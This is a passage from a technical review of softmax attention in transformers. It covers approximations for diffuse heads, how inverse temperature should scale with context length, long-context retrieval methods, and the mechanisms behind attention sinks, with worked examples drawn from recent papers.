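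Bohbot and colleagues tested their rates on English, German and Chinese Wikipedia and news text, using two older language models, BigBird and BERT. The error fell more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, and more slowly still in layers with larger horizons. But the main experiments drew tokens independently from a large pool, so they test the Gaussian assumption more than the independence assumption. The rates were still slow when half the tokens came from a window around the query.

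They also measured the effect on a whole model. BigBird sorted scientific papers into 11 categories with 86.4% accuracy. When each query attended to a random 1,101 tokens, about a quarter of the total, accuracy was 84.5%, and roughly doubling the sample added only 0.7 points. Random sampling suits this task because many tokens in a paper indicate its subject, but it would not suit a task that depends on one sentence.

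A non-Gaussian distribution of scores can matter even when attention is diffuse and the scores have a small standard deviation. Suppose 1% of 10,000 tokens match the query, with score 5 and value 1, while the rest have score 0 and value 0. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.5 and the participation number is about 280. The true output is 0.60, but the mean value plus the covariance of scores and values gives 0.06. An average over the correct two-valued distribution still works well, because the output would typically vary by only 0.02 across random samples of 10,000 tokens.

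*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes a trained first-layer head that gives high scores to tokens identical to the query token. Its scores range from about −50 to 100 before dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If keys have 64 entries, the range after division is still about 19, which is far too wide for the covariance alone to describe the head.

In *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, Mongaras and Larson (2025) trained language models of about 300 million parameters with different kinds of attention to test how many terms of the exponential's power series they need. Every linear version had a clearly higher prediction loss than softmax. They then expanded the exponential in the numerator as a power series and replaced the denominator with a simpler normalisation. With terms up to the tenth order, the loss was almost the same as with softmax. This is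 consistent with scores of several units, where a short series is inaccurate. For a score of 5, the first-order series gives 6 and the tenth-order series gives 146, while the true exponential is 148. Because each model was trained with its own kind of attention, the experiment doesn't measure how well a short series would approximate the heads of an existing softmax model.

There is also evidence that the second-order term is useful on real keys. *Don't Read Everything* (2026) derives a cumulant series for the logarithm of a softmax denominator, in which the mean key gives the first-order term and the covariance of the keys gives the second. *COBS* (Tian, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) used this series to estimate how much attention each block of neighbouring tokens would receive, so that a model could read only the most important blocks.

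On 11 RULER tasks with 32,000 tokens, the existing method, which scores blocks only to first order in the query, averaged 0.30 out of 1. Adding a second-order term based on a compressed covariance, along with other changes, raised the average to 0.82, compared with 0.90 for both exact block totals and full attention. One of the other changes removed rotary position encoding from block selection. This encoding rotates each key by an angle that depends on its position, so averaging the keys mixes content with position. Removing it helped even without the second-order term, so that term doesn't account for the whole gain.

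The detokenization study describes another first-layer head that gives most of its attention to the nearest tokens. If a head spreads its weight over the last 20 tokens, a longer text doesn't give it a larger sample. A single distribution for all positions would also give distant tokens the same average weight as near ones.

One remedy is to use a separate distribution for each distance from the query. Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025) do this in *Scale-invariant Attention*, where scores at distance $t$ are Gaussian with mean $m_t$ and variance $a_t^2$. The denominator is then approximately $\sum_t e^{m_t + a_t^2/2}$. This approximation accounts for distance but still requires enough tokens with substantial weight. Gibson applies a similar idea to an existing model by splitting each score into a position part and a content part.

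The ratio of averages and the bound $\beta^2R^2W/8$ hold for any text because they require no assumptions about how the tokens arose. The Gaussian formula and the convergence rates do require such assumptions, which a given text may not satisfy. For a particular head, one can measure the covariance on sample texts, compare the resulting estimate with the true output, and check how much the numerator and denominator vary from text to text. As with Gibson's calibrated denominators, small errors in these tests support using the approximation only on similar texts.

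## Choosing the limit as the context grows

A head that copies one token from a short text may average over thousands in a long one, even though its matrices are the same. The choice between the sharp and diffuse approximations at the new length depends on how fast the number of tokens scoring just below the top score grows with the context.

### Bounded scores and dispersion

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that bounded scores force every attention weight to shrink in proportion to $1/n$. They call this dispersion. As in Hahn's lemma, the range of the scores limits how far any weight can be from an equal share. If $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores and $\beta = 1$, then

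$$\frac{e^{-R}}{n} \;\le\; a_j \;\le\; \frac{e^{R}}{n}.$$

Veličković and colleagues also argue that ordinary transformers have bounded scores. A finite vocabulary gives finitely many starting vectors, which lie in a bounded region. Feed-forward blocks are continuous, so they map that region to another bounded one. A head's output is an average of value vectors, so it is bounded when they are. The queries and keys in every layer therefore stay within limits that don't depend on the length of the text, unless position embeddings grow with it.

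To show the effect, they trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head put nearly all its weight on the right item at those sizes, but the weight spread out as they repeatedly doubled the set size.

As with Hahn's lemma, the length at which this matters can be very large. If one token scores 20 and all the others score 0, the top token's weight is still 0.998 with a million tokens. It falls to ½ only when $n$ is near $e^{20}$, or about 500 million.

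Real heads vary widely in range. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured ranges from 2.3 to 14.8 in Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, with an average of 5.7, and from 0.1 to 32.7 in Gemma 7B, with an average of 5.8. With a range of 5.7, no token in a row of 4,000 can have more than about 7% of the weight. With a range of 14.8, one token could keep half the weight in a row of up to 2.6 million tokens, and with 32.7, in a row of up to about $10^{14}$. Dispersion therefore rules out a one-token approximation for some heads at ordinary lengths but has no practical effect on others.

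Increasing the inverse temperature with length is one way around Hahn's lemma and can also prevent dispersion, but theorists have derived different rates at which it should increase.

### Equally spaced tokens

In the simplest case, every token vector has length 1 and every pair of vectors has the same dot product $\rho$, between 0 and 1. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, study this arrangement in a head whose query, key and value matrices are all the identity. Each token then scores $\beta$ with itself and $\rho\beta$ with every other token. Its weight on itself is

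$$a_{ii} = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+(n-1)e^{\rho\beta}} = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-(1-\rho)\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = \gamma\log n$, this is approximately $1/(1+n^{1-\gamma(1-\rho)})$. As $n$ grows, the weight goes to 0 if $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$ and to 1 if $\gamma$ is above it. The critical inverse temperature is therefore $(\log n)/(1-\rho)$. Every token receives the average of the whole text well below this value and copies itself well above it.

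With $\rho = 0.5$ and 1,000 tokens, the critical value of $\beta$ is 13.8, and at that value each token places half of its attention weight on itself. If $\beta$ stays at 13.8 while the text grows to 100,000 tokens, this self-weight drops to 0.01. Raising $\beta$ to 23.0 would restore it to ½.

Chen and colleagues describe the change as a phase transition, but at realistic lengths it is gradual.

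| $\beta$ as a multiple of its critical value | Self-weight, 1,000 tokens | Self-weight, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.997 |

Within 10% of the critical value, neither extreme is a good description of the row, even with 100,000 tokens.

Exactly equal spacing needs at least as many dimensions as tokens, which models don't have for long texts. Chen and colleagues therefore also let the dot products vary between a lowest value $\rho_1$ and a highest value $\rho_2$. The critical inverse temperature is still of order $\log n$, but $\gamma$ now has two thresholds. Tokens draw together below $1/(1-\rho_1)$ and copy themselves above $1/(1-\rho_2)$.

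Between these extremes, attention can concentrate on a group of tokens. Suppose a token in a text of 10,000 has a dot product of 0.8 with 100 related tokens and 0.2 with all the rest. At $\beta = 13.8$, the related tokens share 84% of the weight, the token itself has 13%, and the other 9,899 have 2%. Chen and colleagues prove that such a middle phase exists if the group grows like a suitable power of $n$. For a group of $\sqrt n$ tokens with these dot products, the middle phase covers every $\gamma$ from 0.83 to 2.5. A head that leaves the diffuse regime may therefore attend to a hundred tokens, so keeping only its top token would be a mistake.

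### Random scores

Giorlandino and Goldt get a different law for heads with random weights, letting the spread of the scores grow like $\sqrt{\log n}$. They use the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced in 1981. The model describes a system of $N$ parts whose number of states grows exponentially in $N$. Each state has a random Gaussian energy with variance proportional to $N$, and its probability is a softmax of the energies. In an attention row, the $n$ tokens replace the states, so $\log n$ corresponds to $N$. The variance of the scores therefore grows like $\log n$, and their spread like its square root.

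For independent Gaussian scores with standard deviation $\sigma$ and $\beta = 1$, the critical value is $\sigma = \sqrt{2\log n}$. As the calculation for diffuse heads showed, the expected value of the softmax denominator comes mostly from tokens with scores around $\sigma$ standard deviations above the mean. But the highest of $n$ scores is typically only about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. Once $\sigma$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\log n}$, the text usually contains none of the tokens that contribute most to this expected value. The law of large numbers then fails for the denominator, which depends instead on the few highest scores.

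The variance of the denominator depends on the squared exponentials, $e^{2s}$, whose expected value comes from tokens with scores around $2\sigma$ standard deviations above the mean. The text lacks such tokens once $\sigma$ exceeds half the critical value. Above that point, the denominator still converges to its mean as the text grows, but its fluctuations are no longer Gaussian, so a standard error computed from the variance is misleading.

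| Tokens | Gaussian fluctuations fail at $\sigma =$ | Law of large numbers fails at $\sigma =$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 100,000 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

The lower threshold for 10,000 tokens falls between $\sigma = 2$ and $\sigma = 3$, where the denominator's relative error rose from 7% to 90% in the earlier calculation. Giorlandino and Goldt expect their infinite-length formulas to be accurate only below that threshold. Their simulations with 1,024 tokens reproduced the transition, with visible deviations near the critical value.

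Similar tokens raise both thresholds. If the vectors have an average cosine similarity of $\rho$, their shared part adds the same amount to every score in a row, which doesn't change the softmax. Only the remaining fraction $1-\rho$ of the variance separates the tokens, so the critical standard deviation becomes $\sqrt{2\log n/(1-\rho)}$. For 10,000 tokens, a similarity of $\rho = 0.5$ raises it from 4.3 to 6.1.

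These results apply to random weights and bidirectional attention. For models that generate text, Giorlandino and Goldt use the theory only as an approximation for late tokens, because early tokens attend to too few others.

### Counting the competitors

Chen and colleagues trace the disagreement to the gap between the two highest scores in a row. With equally spaced tokens, this gap doesn't shrink as the text grows, and all $n-1$ competitors are that far below the top score. With Gaussian scores, the gap shrinks like $\sigma/\sqrt{2\log n}$, and is about a quarter of a standard deviation for 10,000 tokens, but only a few competitors are that close to the top score.

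Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, turn this into a general rule. Their gap-counting function $N_n(t)$ is the number of tokens whose scores are within $t$ of the top score, including the top token itself. From it they define a critical scale

$$\Lambda_n = \max_{t>0} \frac{\log N_n(t)}{t}.$$

In the row with scores 3, 2, 1, 0, two tokens are within 1 of the top score, three within 2 and four within 3. Dividing the log of each count by its gap gives 0.69, 0.55 and 0.46, and $\Lambda_n$ is the largest of these, 0.69. For equally spaced tokens, the count jumps from 1 to $n$ at a gap of $1-\rho$, so $\Lambda_n$ is $(\log n)/(1-\rho)$, the threshold that Chen and colleagues found. For Gaussian scores, the count near the top grows roughly like $e^{t\sqrt{2\log n}/\sigma}$, so the critical scale is of order $\sqrt{2\log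 n}/\sigma$, which agrees with the random energy model.

Hayase and Karakida prove that if $\beta/\Lambda_n$ goes to infinity as the text grows, attention entropy goes to zero. If the ratio goes to zero, so does the difference between the two largest attention weights. Neither result depends on how the scores arose, but the top score must be unique, because a tie makes $\Lambda_n$ infinite.

Their proof of the first part integrates over the counting function, but ranking the tokens gives the same bound. Let $t_j$ be the distance from the top score to the $j$-th highest, so that $t_1 = 0$. At least $j$ tokens are within $t_j$ of the top, and by the definition of $\Lambda_n$ there can be at most $e^{\Lambda_n t_j}$. Hence $t_j \ge (\log j)/\Lambda_n$, and each exponential $e^{-\beta t_j}$ is at most $j^{-\beta/\Lambda_n}$. One over the top weight is the sum of these exponentials, so for $\beta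 > \Lambda_n$

$$\frac{1}{a_1} = \sum_{j=1}^n e^{-\beta t_j} \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^n j^{-\beta/\Lambda_n} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{\beta-\Lambda_n}.$$

The top weight is therefore at least $1-\Lambda_n/\beta$. This bound has no separate factor of $n$, unlike the bound from the gap alone, because $\Lambda_n$ already accounts for the number of competitors and their distances. At $\beta = 4\Lambda_n$, it guarantees a top weight of 0.75, and the sum in the middle guarantees 0.92.

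For the other direction, let $\Delta$ be the gap at which the maximum in the definition occurs, and let $m$ be the number of tokens within that gap. Each adds at least $e^{-\beta\Delta} = m^{-\beta/\Lambda_n}$ to the same sum, so the top weight is at most $m^{-(1-\beta/\Lambda_n)}$. If $m$ is in the thousands and $\beta$ is well below $\Lambda_n$, no token has a large share.

But $m$ can be as small as 2, and then a low ratio doesn't make a row diffuse. Hayase and Karakida construct a row in which the second token is $(\log 2)/\log n$ below the top and the others are $\log n$ below it. With 10,000 tokens, these distances are 0.075 and 9.2, and $\Lambda_n$ is 9.2. At $\beta = 3.03$, a third of the critical scale, the top two tokens have weights of 0.56 and 0.44 and the other 9,998 have almost nothing. This $\beta$ is too small to separate the two near-tied tokens but large enough to exclude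 the rest.

### The critical scale in trained models

If $\Lambda_n$ grows like $(\log n)^\xi$, an inverse temperature that avoids both extremes must also grow like $(\log n)^\xi$. Hayase and Karakida estimated $\xi$ from the attention scores of two models and compared it with the exponent that worked best in practice.

The first was Qwen-7B-Chat, a language model trained on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. They ran it on books and scientific papers in windows of 16,384 and 32,768 tokens, tried a range of exponents for its inverse temperature, and noted which gave the best predictions. The second was GPT-124M, which they trained from scratch at a length of 1,024 tokens with a learnable inverse temperature for every position. The last column of the table gives the best exponent for Qwen and the learned exponent for GPT.

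| Model and data | Exponent of $\Lambda_n$ from the scores | Best or learned exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16,384 tokens, books | 2.31 | 2.5 |
| Qwen, 16,384 tokens, papers | 2.33 | 2.5 |
| Qwen, 32,768 tokens, books | 1.76 | 2.0 |
| Qwen, 32,768 tokens, papers | 1.74 | 2.0 |
| GPT-124M, SlimPajama web data | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GPT-124M, OpenWebText | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The GPT figures are for the end of training. The theory correctly predicts whether each model's exponent is above or below 1, which is good evidence that no single power of $\log n$ suits every model. The exact agreement is less convincing because the Qwen search used steps of 0.5, the score measurements used only nine documents, and each GPT configuration was trained only once.

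Exponents of $\log n$ also make growth sound faster than it is. Between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, $\log n$ grows by 17%, so $(\log n)^{2.3}$ grows by 43%. Over the same range, $n^{0.26}$ grows by about as much, so these fits are a poor basis for extrapolating to a million tokens.

Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, trained a language model with 120 million parameters and let each head learn its own scaling with length. The heads learned markedly different curves, which averaging over heads would obscure, and a straight line in $\log n$ fitted many of them poorly.

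In the Qwen row that Hayase and Karakida picked as closest to the average at 32,768 tokens, $\Lambda_n$ is 4.2, a maximum reached with four tokens, all within 0.33 of the top score. In the corresponding GPT row, the scale is 1.6, set by six tokens within 1.1 of the top score. In such rows, the critical scale measures how tightly the top few scores are clustered, so it can't be used to tell whether the remaining tokens matter.

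They therefore tested the Qwen rows by setting the inverse temperature to multiples of each row's $\Lambda_n$. The median top weight was about 0.001 at a tenth of $\Lambda_n$, 0.15 to 0.20 at half, 0.40 to 0.45 at $\Lambda_n$, 0.62 to 0.64 at one and a half times, and about 0.96 at four times. At the low end the typical row was diffuse, with a participation number of at least 1,000, so the near-tie construction is not typical of this model. Moving from the diffuse extreme to the sharp one takes a 40-fold increase in $\beta$. A standard head with $\beta = 1$ and the average row's scores would have an inverse temperature of about a quarter of $\Lambda_n$, between these extremes.

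Hayase and Karakida left out the Qwen rows with exact ties for the top score, which were about 7% to 9% of the total. Their theory also takes the scores as given, so it can't predict a new model's exponent from its architecture or training data.

### What long-context fixes reveal

Several methods for running models on long texts already multiply the attention scores by a factor that grows with the length $n$. Scalable-Softmax (SSMax) uses the factor $s\log n$, where $s$ is learned for each head. YaRN multiplies both the queries and the keys by $1 + 0.1\log(n/n_{\text{train}})$, where $n_{\text{train}}$ is the training length, so the scores are multiplied by the square of this factor.

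When the context grows from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens, YaRN's factor is 1.30. A factor proportional to $\log n$, which Qwen uses by default, is 1.15. At an exponent of 1.75, $\Lambda_n$ grows by a factor of 1.28 over the same range. The comparison is rough, because YaRN applies one factor to the whole window while the measurements followed positions within it, but it fits the finding that Qwen's default wasn't the best choice at these lengths.

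Retrieval is a harder test. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to take a question and a collection of documents and output the code number of the document containing the answer. Training used 256 documents at a time, and the largest test used 10,000, or about a million tokens. The table gives results on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, including measurements in layer 19, where the model selects the first digit of its answer.

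| Documents | Correct answers | Right document's share of layer 19's attention output | Questions where some layer-19 head ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 0.91 | 98% |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 0.19 | 51% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 0.06 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 8% |

The attention output kept 64% of its size between the first row and the last, but by the last row it was an average of irrelevant documents. Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the collapse to the growth of the softmax denominator.

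The longer context explains only part of the fall in the right document's contribution relative to the others. If the scores had stayed the same, 20 times as many documents would have reduced this ratio by a factor of roughly 20, but it fell by a factor of about 350. This is partly because the right document's own score declined. By 10,000 documents it rarely had the top score in any head, and hard attention would also fail in that case.

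How the collections were built probably contributed as well. Each question had 24 "hard negatives", documents chosen because they resemble a correct answer. All 24 are in the collection of 10,000, but the random selection for the collection of 500 would include only one for every four questions on average. The number of close competitors therefore grew about 100-fold while the collection grew 20-fold. Unlike a law based on $n$ alone, the gap-counting function accounts for this difference.

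Gollapudi and colleagues then tried changing the inverse temperature and the number of competitors separately. For SSMax, if the right document leads a typical competitor by $\Delta$, its weight among $N$ documents is about

$$\frac{1}{1+N^{1-s\Delta}}.$$

This is the formula for equally spaced tokens again. The weight stays high only if $s\Delta$ exceeds 1, so at the starting value of $s = 0.43$, the lead must exceed 2.3 points. With 10,000 documents, SSMax raised accuracy from 0.2% to about 17%. Accuracy was only 2.5% with a learned constant added to the denominator, which doesn't change the relative weights of the documents.

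Keeping only the best 256 documents after layer 16 reached 18.8%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model built from the same base. This reduces the number of competitors to what the later layers were trained on, without changing $\beta$. Both interventions help, which is evidence for the theory because each raises $\beta$ relative to the critical scale. On LIMIT, a test based on word matching, SSMax alone reached 1.3% with 10,000 documents, and the two interventions together reached 13.5%.

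SSMax raised the right document's share of layer 19's attention at 10,000 documents from 0.18% to only 1.9%. The model could sometimes answer correctly using a head output for which a one-document approximation would be very inaccurate.

Raising the inverse temperature also makes errors worse when the wrong token has the highest score. For this reason, Veličković and colleagues warn against switching a trained model to hard attention, which would give that token all the weight.

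A more radical remedy replaces softmax with entmax, which gives many tokens a weight of exactly zero. For a parameter $\alpha$ above 1, the weight of a token with score $s_j$ is

$$a_j = \big[(\alpha-1)s_j - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise, and $\tau$ is set so that the weights sum to 1. No weight can exceed 1, so the bracket for the top token is at most 1. Any token at least $1/(\alpha-1)$ below the top must then have a weight of zero. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the cutoff is 2 points. If one token leads 99,999 others by 10, softmax gives it 18% of the weight and entmax gives it everything.

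Entmax therefore escapes the dispersion theorem, but only for rows where few tokens score near the maximum. At most $N_n(1/(\alpha-1))$ tokens get positive weight, and if that count grows in proportion to $n$, attention can spread just as it does with softmax. Vasylenko and colleagues also point out that a fixed cutoff may exclude too much as the text grows, because the range of Gaussian scores widens, so they let each head learn whether to sharpen or soften with length. Their model recalled stored associations with 95.3% accuracy on sequences of 65,000 tokens after training on sequences of 64. In language models, Huang and colleagues use entmax to choose blocks of text in *DashAttention*, and match the accuracy of full attention while skipping 75% of it.

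### A rule for choosing the limit

If the whole attention row is available, its weights show directly which approximation is suitable. The counting function is useful when only the scores at another temperature, or a forecast of the scores at another length, are available. Find the distance $t$ from the top score at which $N_n(t)e^{-\beta t}$ is largest, and call that largest value $P$. Hayase and Karakida prove that

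$$P \;\le\; \frac{1}{a_1} \;\le\; (1+\log n)\,P.$$

The lower bound holds because each of the $N_n(t)$ tokens contributes at least $e^{-\beta t}$. For the upper bound, the $j$-th ranked token contributes at most $P/j$, and the sum of $1/j$ up to $n$ is at most $1+\log n$.

The number of tokens within the distance $t$ where the peak occurs then suggests which approximation to try.

| Row | Tokens within the peak distance | $P$ | Top weight | Approximation to try |
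|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token leads by 10, 1,000 tokens, $\beta = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | Top token |
| Near-tie, 10,000 tokens, $\beta = 3.03$ | 2 | 1.6 | 0.56 | Top two tokens |
| 100 related tokens out of 10,000, $\beta = 13.8$ | 101 | 6.4 | 0.13 | Those 101 tokens |
| Gaussian scores, $\sigma = 1$, 10,000 tokens, $\beta = 1$ | about 3,800 | about 110 | about 0.003 | Average over a distribution |
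| One token leads by 10, 100,000 tokens, $\beta = 1$ | 100,000 | 4.5 | 0.18 | Top token plus an average of the rest |

The last row shows why the count should be read together with the top weight. Nearly all the competitors matter, but one token still has 18% of the weight, so an average over a distribution would have to treat that token separately. The count is only a first guess, because the tokens within the peak distance are guaranteed to hold only $1/(1+\log n)$ of the weight, or about 10% for 10,000 tokens. The discarded weight gives the actual error of a sharp approximation, and the participation number and the spread of the scores give that of a diffuse one.

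The simplest way to forecast attention in a longer text is to assume that the top token's lead stays the same and the number of competitors at each distance grows in proportion to $n$. Under this assumption, the row with a lead of 10 moves from the first line of the table to the last. The assumption can fail, as it did in the retrieval experiment, where close competitors multiplied five times as fast as the collection and the right document's own score fell. Counting the competitors at each distance in sample texts of the target length avoids both problems.

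## Separating out the attention sink before estimating

Many heads give much of their weight to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Such a head looks sharp by the measures used so far. But the first token often contributes little to the head's output, so an approximation that keeps only that token can lose nearly all of it. It is safer to separate the first token from the rest of the row before choosing an approximation.

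### Weight that doesn't depend on meaning

Xiao and colleagues named this phenomenon the attention sink in 2023, while trying to run language models on endless text by storing only the most recent tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) recounts that this worked until the first few tokens dropped out of storage, when the models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by orders of magnitude. Always keeping the first four tokens solved the problem, although they carry almost no meaning.

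*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measured how common sinks are. It counted a head as having a sink if, on average, the head put more than 30% of its attention weight on the first token. The table gives the percentage of heads that met this test.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
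| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

Attention sinks also appear in random text, so they don't depend on meaning. They disappear from Mistral and LLaMA when every token is the same, because those models don't add a position vector to each token. Gu and colleagues prove that identical tokens then have identical vectors in every layer, so every token attracts as much attention as the first and the attention weight spreads out. GPT-2 does add position vectors, which keep the first token distinct.

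The sink can form on a token other than the first. When Gu and colleagues trained small models on texts that all had the same token in second or third place, the sink moved to that token. Sinks can also form on full stops and line breaks.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that, in a standard model, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

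### How the first token attracts attention

A token gets a high score if its key is long or points in the same direction as the query. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is shorter than other keys but aligns with the queries so much better that it still gets a high score. Its value vector is also much shorter than the others, so the head gives a lot of weight to a token that adds little to the output.

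These keys and values come from a token vector in which a few entries, called massive activations, are far larger than the rest, often by several orders of magnitude. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced these entries through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early blocks, mainly feed-forward ones, add the huge entries. Later blocks add much smaller amounts, so the entries persist until blocks near the end of the network cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 attention and feed-forward blocks in total, the entries appear at block 4 and disappear at block 62.

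Massive activations make the sink's key and value nearly constant, because each block rescales a token's vector to a standard size before using it. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries of about 1 and two of them grow to 1,000. Rescaling shrinks these two to about 45 and the others to about 0.045, so any information in the others has little effect on the key or the value.

Under causal masking, the first token can attend only to itself. If every text begins with the same start token, that token's vector at each layer is the same in every text, so its key and value need to be computed only once. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *BOS Summary* that this vector hardly varies with the input in two Qwen vision-language models.

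They then let the first token attend to the whole prompt in a single layer. Its vector differed enough between prompts to identify the correct prompt out of 500 in up to 68% of cases in one model and 97% in the other. Later tokens also attended to the first token less, with the average drop ranging from 2 to 52 percentage points across the five settings they tested. A constant vector therefore seems to help a token act as a sink, though much more in some models than in others.

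### A way for a head to do nothing

Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head can't produce a zero output by setting all its weights to zero. But it can give nearly all its weight to a token with a value close to zero. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two examples from earlier research. A head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. A head in Llama 2 7B attends to various tokens when the input is program code, but mostly to the first token when it is Wikipedia text.

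Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove how small the sink's value must be. If the sink has at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the weight, the output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$, then the sink's value $v_1$ satisfies

$$\|v_1\| \;\le\; \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.01V$, the length of the sink's value vector is at most 2% of $V$. If the sink receives only 80% of the attention weight and $\delta$ stays the same, the limit rises to 26% of $V$, which is too loose to justify ignoring the sink's contribution.

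Ran-Milo proves that softmax attention can't solve a certain task without a sink. Each input has a fixed start token, one trigger token at a random position, and ordinary tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the start token. At every other position, it must output zero.

The proof for one layer begins at position 1, where the start token can attend only to itself and must output zero, so its value must be close to zero. If the token at position 2 isn't the trigger, it must also output zero, and it can attend only to the start token and itself. So either it gives itself almost no weight or its own value is close to zero too. The proof reduces later positions to short texts like this one. The values of ordinary tokens can't all be close to zero, because the model has to output their average at the trigger, so the weight must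 go to the start token instead.

The theorem guarantees that, for any chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level below which every one-layer softmax model gives the start token at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention weight at every non-trigger position, on all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs. For models with several layers, it guarantees only that such a sink appears in at least one layer, at one or more positions other than the start and the trigger.

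The control is ReLU attention, which replaces each negative score with zero and divides by the number of tokens, so the weights don't have to sum to 1. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer ReLU model that gives equal positive scores to the tokens it must average at the trigger, and zero scores everywhere else. This model solves the task exactly and never attends to the start token.

In experiments with 16-token inputs, trained softmax models formed sinks and ReLU models did not. One head in a four-layer softmax model with four heads per layer had no sink, which is consistent with the theorem.

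The theorem covers attention layers without feed-forward blocks or residual connections, and it requires a very small error on every input. A language model can tolerate a small unwanted output from a head, so the theorem doesn't prove that every language model needs sinks.

### Other explanations for sinks

Rizwan and colleagues provide some evidence that real training creates the same pressure. They trained a softmax model of about a million parameters to find a planted item in a text. When the model also had to predict the next token at every position, it gave the first token 31.6% of its attention. When it was trained only on the final answer, it gave the first token 4.9%, presumably because heads no longer had to avoid harmful outputs at the other positions. The three runs with prediction at every position ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, all above the 5.1% maximum without it. Neither version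 found the item much more often than random guessing among the planted values would.

Gu and colleagues tested how normalisation affects attention sinks in language models. When they replaced the exponential in softmax with a sigmoid but still required the weights to sum to 1, 30% of heads had sinks. Without that requirement, only 0.4% did, and the prediction loss was slightly lower. In a model with a billion parameters, replacing softmax with the unnormalised sigmoid reduced the share of heads with sinks from 45% to 2.5% but raised the loss from 3.07 to 3.10.

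Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks limit how much information heads mix between tokens. This is compatible with the do-nothing explanation, since a head with no output doesn't mix anything.

Sun and colleagues give more weight to architecture. They argue that sinks depend mainly on the dimension of the queries and keys and on the lengths of the training texts, and that sinks bias some heads towards nearby tokens. They say sinks and massive activations occur together because modern models normalise each block's input rather than its output, and report that either can be suppressed without making the model worse at predicting text. Gu and colleagues' results fit this account. When they normalised after each block instead of before it, 13.5% of heads still had sinks, down from 18.2%, but massive activations no longer persisted from block to block.

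Some sinks do carry information. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues distinguish do-nothing sinks from "broadcast" sinks, which have value vectors of ordinary length and add nearly the same vector to every token. Setting a sink's value to zero changed the model's final representations substantially for broadcast sinks but very little for do-nothing sinks. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from another image had a much smaller effect than zeroing it, so these sinks add a largely constant vector across images. It is less clear whether language models have the same two types, because the evidence comes from image models.

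Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied how GPT-2 produces its sinks. The model adds a learned constant, the query bias, to every query. The dot product of this bias with a token's key shifts that token's score by the same amount for every query. The shift is unusually large for the first token because the first feed-forward block turns the first position's embedding into a vector with three massive activations, which the key matrices map to a key aligned with the query bias.

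They tested this explanation by changing parts of the model and measuring the average attention weight on the first token across 300 texts of 40 tokens each.

| Change to GPT-2 | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Remove the query biases | 25.1% |
| Give the first token the second position's embedding | 1.7% |
| Swap the processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 3.5% |
| Swap their raw position signals instead | 55.7% |
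| Erase the first token's word embedding | 56.1% |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns for the massive activations | 36.7% |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 56.3% |

The table is strong evidence that GPT-2's sink depends on position rather than on the word. But other models form sinks without query biases, without position embeddings, or without feed-forward blocks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures build sinks in different ways, so the mechanism in GPT-2 can't explain why sinks are so common. Softmax could explain it, because it forces a head's attention weights to sum to one even when the head should add nothing to the output.

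### Splitting the output in two

For estimation, it is enough to know the sink's key and value. Let the sink be token 1, take $\beta = 1$, and let $w$ be the total weight on all the other tokens. The head's output is exactly

$$o = (1-w)\,v_1 + w\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \frac{\sum_{j\ge2} e^{s_j}v_j}{\sum_{j\ge2} e^{s_j}}.$$

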